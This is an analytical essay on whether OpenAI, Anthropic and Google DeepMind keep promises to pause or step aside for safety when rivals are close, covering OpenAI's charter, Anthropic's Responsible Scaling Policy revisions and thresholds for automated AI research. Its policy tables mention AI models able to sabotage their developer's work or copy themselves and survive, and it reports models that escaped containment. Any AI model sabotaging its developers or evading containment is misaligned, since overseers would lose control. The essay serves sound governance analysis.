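The argument that OpenAI should already have stepped aside by 2026 starts from Altman's forecast. Not For Private Gain cites an August 2026 interview in which he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI was that close and its main American rivals were only a few months behind, those rivals surely had better-than-even odds of success within two years. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, made safety central to its public identity, and OpenAI's board had considered putting Anthropic's chief executive in charge of OpenAI. On this reading, Anthropic was a careful project close to AGI, and OpenAI was obliged to help it.

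The case against this reading rests mainly on the words "before we do". Altman was predicting that OpenAI would soon build AGI, and the charter does not commit OpenAI to stop competing if it expects to get there first or at the same time as its rival. Altman might also call a system AGI before it met the charter's demanding definition. And if a third company was close behind, OpenAI's withdrawal would have given Anthropic little time to slow down.

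The first reading is convincing about how near AGI was, at least if one accepts Altman's forecast, but it does not establish that Anthropic was ahead. That is almost impossible to establish when competition is close, because all the leading developers are inside the two-year window together and each has grounds to believe that it will win.

In 2026, OpenAI stopped some work after failures to contain its models and under its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities. It did not stop this work to let a rival go first.

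### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a promise to stop competing with a safer project. In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI might wait during this joint work, but it would not have to stop competing.

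Altman gave no reason for leaving the clause out. He promised that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not explain how the new principles related to the charter. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the promise to step aside was missing and mentioned the company's rivalry with Anthropic. Another press account, *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, called the new document a 180-degree shift and inferred that OpenAI would put competing first if it had to.

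There is no public sign that OpenAI linked the omission to the closeness of its rivals. A crowded race makes the promise less useful, but whether Altman left it out for this reason is a guess. His first principle suggests another possible reason. He wrote that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and a merger between two leading developers would concentrate it further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, argued more directly that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. It proposed shared safety standards, which rivals could adopt without leaving the race.

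OpenAI's deal with Microsoft contained a different AGI clause, under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when AGI arrived. The clause did not require OpenAI to help a competitor. Willison (2026) wrote that it appeared to end on 27 April, the day after Altman's post.

Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI came to trial that spring, but press accounts of the arguments focus on matters other than the promise. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer argued in closing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to share the company's technology openly or put safety first, as its "founding charter" required. OpenAI published its 2018 charter more than two years after it was founded, so "founding charter" may refer to earlier documents. The jury sided with Altman,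 KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but its verdict did not settle what the assist clause requires.

The charter stayed on OpenAI's website. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that it still contained the clause, and that OpenAI had said little publicly about how it regarded the commitment. By then OpenAI had two public statements of its principles, and only the older one, the charter, included the promise. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) had named the five newer principles as the ones guiding its work. Not For Private Gain asked the company to say in its first annual report, due around the end of October, whether it still stood by the promise and what it had done to prepare to keep it.

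## Staying at the frontier to shape what others do

Anthropic has built its strategy around the argument in OpenAI's charter that a company must be on the cutting edge to have influence. On this view, a careful developer does good by being among the leaders, even if it never gets far enough ahead to slow down safely.

Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top". He wrote in November 2026 that the phrase means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring them about at other companies, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

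The footnote matters when developers are only a few months apart. A plan that depends on having a lead fails without one, but a race to the top can continue as long as the careful company stays close to the frontier. How close it must stay depends on how it hopes to influence other developers.

### Research on the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so nobody can make much progress on them without such systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against a written set of principles. Researchers want these methods to work on future models, so they need to see how the methods change as models grow.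 Work on a model's training or inner workings requires building models in-house, so paying to use another company's model would not be enough.

*The Checklist*, a plan written at Anthropic, also treats safety work as largely dependent on frontier technology. The risks it describes are running short of computing power, botching a major pretraining run, and missing a change in how the best models are built.

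None of this requires a lead. The research is still useful when it comes from a company in second place, though it loses some value with each month that company is behind. Suppose a dangerous tendency first appears at a certain level of ability, and the careful company reaches that level three months after the leader and then needs two months to find a fix. The leader has the problem for five months before it can use the fix. If both companies had reached that level at the same time, the wait would have been two months, and if the careful company had got there a month earlier, the other company would have waited only one.

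Anthropic also wanted to find out how hard the safety problem is. If the problem turned out to be practically unsolvable, the company's job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the alarm". Anthropic wrote that it should act as though the problem might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Critics complain that it has never publicly explained what would persuade it of this. In November 2026, Amodei held that people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

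### Setting an example

A published safety technique can spread to any company that reads the paper, whichever developer is ahead, but practices that cost money or slow a company down are harder to pass on. Karnofsky has argued that a company is much more likely to copy something that already works elsewhere than to experiment for itself. A developer that tries a new form of security or oversight and stays in business makes it easier for others to follow.

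Shaping what other developers do depends more on a company's commercial health than on being in first place. If a company adopts strict safeguards and then falls a year behind, its rivals will conclude that strict safeguards are a competitive disadvantage.

The leader has more to give up, which makes its example harder to ignore. In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record against Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was keeping the Mythos models from general release for four months. Amodei thought the delay had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. A company with no lead could have made the same decision, but it would have fallen further behind, and its rivals might have taken that as a warning.

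### Recruits and customers

Amodei describes hiring in the most detail. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This plan works only if the best researchers want to work at Anthropic, which probably requires the company to be near the frontier. But a candidate with two good offers is unlikely to care whether one company is a month ahead of the other.

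A Chinese profile of Anthropic, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), counted 44 people who had moved there from OpenAI and nine who had gone the other way. That fits Amodei's account, but people had other reasons to join: the same article reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $60 billion, and that the company was preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

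Amodei writes only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect, and they can also have the opposite one. He says Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. According to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic speaker at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June acknowledged that its safeguards would at first block some harmless requests. The Pentagon refused to promise in writing that it would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic lost a $200 million contract.

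Customers have good reason to pay for a model that protects their data and does what they ask. They have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a bioweapon, especially if it makes the model more annoying to use. A clear lead helps, because people will put up with a lot from a model that nobody else can match. But customers who put up with safeguards are buying the model despite them, and may leave when a rival catches up.

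### A voice in policy

Governments pay attention to companies that matter commercially. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, even CA23 (2026), a severe critic of the company, counts the policy influence that commercial success brings as an argument in Anthropic's favour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had used its influence to push for laws that require transparency, export controls on chips, and the collection of data on AI's effects on work. He admitted that these measures were not enough, but said they had felt like all that was possible.

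A company in third place can have the size and reputation that most lobbying requires, but its position in the race matters more when it proposes a slowdown. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, argues that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to offer a draw. A company in fourth place that asks everyone to stop would obviously benefit if the others agreed.

When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed. Agreeing required very little of the three men, so it's weak evidence that Anthropic can change what their companies do.

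A company can also use its influence to serve its own interests. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported the view of analysts and former government evaluators that both companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. One of Calvin's complaints was that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said that the company had played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and had argued for a stronger version. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

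### Which practices have spread

Scaling policies offer the best test of Anthropic's influence. In these documents, a developer explains what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments to publish such frameworks.

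Legislation came later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice goes further on paper, because companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable.

The order of events fits Amodei's story, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before any of these laws required them. But the two companies might have written something similar without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky had developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. Anthropic deserves some credit for going first and showing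 that a company could operate under such a policy. Government pressure probably had more influence on the companies that came later.

A developer's example can also help safety practices become law. Karnofsky found that policymakers cared enormously about whether a practice was feasible without slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require something that companies already did. But this means the practices most likely to become law are those that barely slow developers down, and adopting them gives a developer no extra time for safety.

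Anthropic's influence is harder to find in published risk reports. Its first reports under the current system came out in February 2026 and covered models it used only internally as well as those it had released. Karnofsky hoped rivals would feel pressure to match their quality. But SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release new frontier models, so a rival that publishes a risk report may only be obeying the law. If a rival published a report on its unreleased models, that would be better evidence that it was following Anthropic.

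A more recent case is independent evaluators who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Amodei proposed them on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic committed to having them regardless of what its rivals did. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices on 29 September. Amodei says that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. If so, the idea spread in seventeen days, too quickly for anyone to have seen how it worked at Anthropic. The White House did more to spread it than Anthropic's example did, though Anthropic may have brought the idea to the White House's attention.

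Karnofsky once expected the race to the top to work by having companies compete over the wording of their policies, which would then make them behave better. He now thinks committed employees at some companies do good things in the spirit of a policy, and other companies then match whatever is visible. If he is right, practices that outsiders can't see will hardly spread. That is a serious weakness when the most capable models may spend months in internal use.

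A leading developer's influence can also lower standards, because others may copy it when it weakens its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Some readers of the new policy feared that if no company committed to showing that its risks were low, making no such commitment would become normal for the industry.

Even so, CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The evidence supports this, but the evidence that Anthropic has made its rivals more willing to slow down is much weaker.

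### The cost of pushing the frontier

A careful developer at the frontier also pushes it forward, and may speed up the race just as a company seeking a lead would. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but at first it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that a release might have set off an arms race, and that waiting was "very commercially expensive". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. The episode is consistent with the view that restraint by a single company achieves little, and also with the view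 that Anthropic made matters worse by then joining the race.

How much one more developer speeds up AI progress depends partly on how far apart the developers are. If a rival would have released an equally capable model two months later, Anthropic's release brings that level of ability forward by two months at most. So the narrow gaps that threaten plans relying on a lead also limit the direct harm from staying at the frontier. The indirect harm is much harder to estimate. Each release may prompt rivals to spend more and hurry their next model, which over several years could speed up progress by far more than two months.

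Some people have argued that competition slows the field down. *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release of Claude 3 Opus in 2024 by arguing that a single company with the best model could charge high prices, while several comparable companies would have to split the available investment. This argument holds only if total investment stays roughly the same. Calvin's list of complaints included deals by Anthropic alone for $500 billion of computing power, so competition does not seem to have left developers short of money.

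Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and encouraging its rivals to join both. He thinks the practices at the "top" are woefully inadequate to make superintelligence safe, though encouraging both races might be a fair exchange if they were good enough. He also points to Amodei's footnote, since a company has less reason to fight for first place if it can race to the top from second.

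That is a strong argument, and Anthropic has not answered it consistently. According to Calvin's list, the company said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, but told Calvin that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. By most people's standards, a company two months behind the leader is still at the frontier, so Amodei's case supports keeping up with the leaders much better than trying to beat them.

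CA23 suspects that Anthropic wants first place for another reason. Based on the company's behaviour, CA23 believes it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If this is right, Anthropic's strategy depends on having time to spare after all, and a narrow lead threatens it as much as it threatens any other such plan.

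### What Anthropic said about advancing capabilities

Several people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed it had committed not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, believed after talking with Amodei that the company was committed not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed policy, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to release first. A critic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had a similar impression.

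Claude's first two versions seemed to follow this policy. In March 2024, however, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the new model family set industry benchmarks. Some defenders replied that Opus had barely moved the frontier and was not much better than GPT-4, except on one test of graduate-level science.

Anthropic employees replied instead that the company had never made such a promise. One researcher wrote that, before joining, he had understood the strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. Others told a critic that staying behind might have been a priority at the time but was never an explicit commitment.

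Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views partly supports both sides. The company wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research unpublished because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Neither passage makes a promise about later models. Still, Moskovitz and Branwen came away from separate conversations with much the same idea, and it matched what Anthropic was doing at the time, so Amodei probably did describe something like it as the plan. Their recollections don't establish whether he promised to keep to it.

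Anthropic no longer talks this way. Fortune reported that the company's speaker at the launch of Claude Fable 5 said "we are pushing the frontier in a safe manner". Some critics could accept a change of plan but object that Anthropic never clearly announced one. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees assured him that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it, whatever the company might once have implied about the frontier.

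## Promises to pause at danger thresholds, and how they came to depend on rivals

A developer that makes a threshold commitment names the capabilities it considers dangerous, decides what safeguards each one requires, and promises to pause if a model develops one before the safeguards are ready. One threshold might be the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and another might be the ability to do the work of the developer's own researchers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said in advance when the company would pause, so employees could tell critics to hold the company to it.

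The original promise was to pause until the safeguards were ready, even if the company had no lead or lost it during the pause. People who disagreed about AI could accept it, since a company that thought dangerous models were decades away gave up very little by promising to stop when they arrived. The promise also gave companies a reason to prepare, because one that neglected its security would be unable to train or sell its next model.

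A promise to pause is harder to keep when rivals are close, because a developer that stops for even a few months could lose its lead.

### The promise of 2023

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each, calling each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place before its models reached the next capability level.

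Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. The company could imagine loosening its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote in the new policy widened the exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would add little to the total risk. It would then say publicly how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to regulate.

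Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It doubled the time between full evaluations to six months. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, previously a threshold for stronger safeguards, now only prompted more testing. In May 2025, eight days before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the dangers in question.

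These changes made it harder for an outsider to tell when Anthropic would have to stop, though each can be defended on its own, and some of the original tests were crude.

### Version 3.0 and the collective-action argument

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on several developers, so if one pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace. The one that paused loses its ability to do safety research, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

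Whether the argument works depends on how dangerous the pausing company is compared with its rivals. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If one of them pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. The pause would make the world less safe only if losing that company's research and example raised each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 percent to almost 15 percent.

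Suppose the company that pauses is much safer than its rivals, with a 2 percent risk against 15 percent for each of them. The total risk is 29 percent if the company continues and 28 percent if it pauses, so the pause backfires if it raises each rival's risk by just one percentage point.

Anthropic's old promise required it to pause only when its own safeguards had fallen short. A company in that position may be no safer than its rivals, though Anthropic presumably sees itself as much safer. Anthropic's argument also relies on the assumption that a company loses its influence when it pauses, although it could keep selling and studying its existing models. That assumption is reasonable for a pause of a year or more, but much less reasonable for a pause of two months.

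Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks all frontier developers ought to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same structure:

| Threshold | What every developer should be able to show | What Anthropic plans to do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams get no significant help from using or stealing the model | Maintain its ASL-3 protections; it expects to meet the industry standard |
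| Help with new types of chemical or biological weapon | The same, even for well-funded teams | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on the likeliest threats |
| AI able to sabotage its developer's work | Its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its systems, monitoring and risks; it expects to meet the industry standard |
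| AI that dramatically speeds up research, above all AI research | State-backed teams and malicious insiders get no significant help, and the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own | Ambitious security research, AI-checked logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and outside review |

For the last threshold, the industry standard would require a developer to stop even its chief executive from getting round the rules on internal use, and would probably require security that could keep out most government hackers. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Its own plans therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations when AI is speeding up AI research, which is also when a developer would stop under most of the plans for using a lead.

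Some obligations remain whatever rivals do. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and grade itself on them, though it describes these as "not hard commitments". If it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to persuade governments to act. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in how the company is run, must also approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use its rivals as an excuse, but they don't require it to stop.

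### The commitments in Appendix A

What remains of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. It has three parts, which have not changed since February:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic in the lead.** It has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
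| **Careful competitors.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, with delays as needed |
| **A better safeguard elsewhere.** It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

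Anthropic promises that, if it is in the lead, it will use that lead for safety, much as Karnofsky's Magma would have done. The wording is a problem because the promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its competitors, but lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant".

Suppose "soon" means within three months, and Anthropic's estimate of its lead could be off by two months. Anthropic would then need to estimate its lead at more than five months before it had clear evidence. Now suppose its lead is actually six months, a "significant" lead means three months, and the nearest rival does not depend on copying. Anthropic could then pause for three months. If its safety work needed five months, the promise would lapse with two months of work left, and nothing else in the appendix would necessarily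 stop Anthropic from proceeding.

Uncertainty also now favors continuing development. The 2024 version required a company unsure whether its model was near a threshold to treat it as though it might be, but Appendix A imposes no duty to delay on a company that is unsure about its rivals. Anthropic will usually be unsure, because developers hide their best models from one another, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

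A different weakness of the commitment about careful competitors is that one careless developer is enough to cancel it. If each of four rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of being careful, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The chance that all four are careful and Anthropic has strong evidence of it must be lower.

If a careless rival were two months behind, Anthropic would not have a significant lead and its competitors would not all be careful, so it has made no promise to delay in that situation. Safety researchers have worried most about this kind of race, and Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that it is common.

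Readers soon asked whether Anthropic had given up pausing altogether. In April 2026 it issued version 3.1 and explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, as it had been under version 3.0. The appendix now adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in other cases. Any company is free to pause, so the addition is a statement of intent. That intent may be sincere, since Anthropic delayed its next training run that November, one of the steps that Amodei described as voluntary.

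### How close Anthropic is to the threshold

A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, so both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on how it defines that threshold. Anthropic has revised the definition twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling researchers' output might increase that rate by much less.

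Under version 3.4, either of two conditions crosses the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes, or expects, progress at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, whichever is faster. For the second condition, automated research must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

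In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement in a year, for a total of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At twice that rate, two years' progress would happen in one, for a total of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

The July revision also settled how to treat a case where AI speeds up progress only enough to offset a slowdown from other sources. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, even if progress would be much slower without AI, because it reasons that the overall rate might simply stay the same. This fits its aim of detecting runaway self-improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could come to rely heavily on AI systems to do research before the threshold applied.

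METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

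On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the announcement was about where Anthropic's research is heading and the documentation was about a single model.

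The difference matters because the promise in Appendix A is about a highly capable *model* that Anthropic has or is about to have. If the future models Anthropic has in mind are only weeks away, it has met the first half of the condition for delaying as the leader. The filing did not identify the models or say when they would arrive. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which seems unattainable while the leading developers are months apart or less. Anthropic could therefore pass the most important threshold in its policy without being obliged to pause.

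Crossing the threshold does mean that an outside reviewer must examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model, and that Anthropic's plans for security, logging and alignment testing become due. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 remained Anthropic's current policy on 2 December.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

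Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. When it revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that they would protect society only if all the relevant developers provided similar protection, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

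That April, OpenAI added a narrower clause to its Preparedness Framework. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

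OpenAI's requirements stand unless a rival does something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay begins only if its rivals are far behind or all careful. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI is still bound by its requirements, but Anthropic has no duty to delay. OpenAI's trigger is also easier to check, since the public can see what a rival has released. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the phrase "comparable safeguards" gives it wide discretion.

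On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and kept preparing to release the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. A rival that skipped such monitoring could spend the difference on capability research, which is the kind of pressure the 2025 clause was meant to address.

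OpenAI has since gone further on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and error, before continuing it. OpenAI wanted the documentation to approach a safety case, the structured argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, and was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* then described separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, which is an improvement on a policy aimed mainly at public releases.

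By the end of the year OpenAI was making much the same argument about rivals as Anthropic. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wanted all developers to prove their safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it. It keeps the original idea of pausing at a threshold, but a developer would now expect its rivals to stop at the same point.

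### A correction or a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy. He expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but he gives its exact wording less weight than usual.

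Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a "living document", which it would revise as it learned more. It also argues that keeping the old promise might have made the world less safe, and that it now tells the public more about its risks than before. On this view, a company that no longer believes in a promise should change it openly, well before reaching the threshold, rather than let everyone rely on it and then abandon it under pressure.

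The living-document defence justifies changing the tests better than it justifies making the pause depend on rivals. Nobody in 2023 knew how to test for dangerous capabilities in the models of 2026, so anyone relying on the policy should have expected the tests to change. But Anthropic already knew about the problem of careless rivals. It had written exceptions for it in 2023 and 2024 and still kept the promise to pause. Such a promise is valuable mainly because it holds when a competitor gives the company a reason to break it.

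Anthropic's account of the old policy also makes the change look more like a choice between two extremes than it was. It describes the earlier version as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to" whether other developers did the same, and omits the exception in the 2024 footnote. Anthropic could have kept both the promise and the exception. It could then have continued if a rival was endangering the world, but would have had to pause if it was only unsure about its rivals or if its lead was too small.

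The critics are right that Anthropic broke a promise, at least in the ordinary sense. The policy allowed the board to amend it, but employees had presented it to outsiders as firmer than that. Anthropic is also right that one developer's pause may do little good, and it deserves some credit for changing the policy before it had a model that would have forced the decision. But a good reason for breaking a promise does not make the next one easier to rely on, and every plan in which a careful company wins a lead and then stops requires people to trust that company's promise to stop.

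### How much rivals had to do with it

Anthropic said it dropped the unilateral pause because of competition, an argument that makes sense only if competitors are fairly close. If the nearest one were three years behind, Anthropic could pause for a year and still be ahead. The appendix accordingly restores the duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. But Anthropic cited no measurement showing that the gap had narrowed. It was preparing for a future in which rivals were both close and careless, and it might have made the same change with a lead of six months or more.

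The difficulty of the old standards probably mattered too, especially to the timing. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important threshold for AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. If it had decided otherwise, the old policy would have required a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The next level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic also said that specific lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. A company without rivals can also find a standard hard to meet, but a company with rivals loses much more by delaying until it can meet it.

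The competitive argument also depends on the absence of regulation. If the law required every frontier developer to meet the same standard, Anthropic could pause without handing the lead to anyone less careful. In its policy, Anthropic says that third-party oversight of all relevant developers is probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice, and that it hopes countries will agree on similar rules. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he now wants legislation that would limit how fast developers can go.

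Anthropic did not give commercial pressure as a reason for the February decision, and there is little direct evidence that bears on whether it played a part. The pressure was certainly strong by October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the company's prospectus as a plan to automate its own research, with a warning that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company that tells investors this has a financial reason to avoid a binding promise to stop, whether its nearest rival is two months behind or eight. Mowshowitz also took the document to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself, though within five weeks Amodei had announced the training delay.

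## A national lead as the margin: the United States and China

Another version of the plan relies on a country's lead instead of a company's. American developers would slow down together and use up part of their lead over China, which is longer than the lead any of them has over its American rivals. In an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei said this would be easier to arrange than a slowdown that included China, because Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", while no authority stands above the United States and China.

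### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

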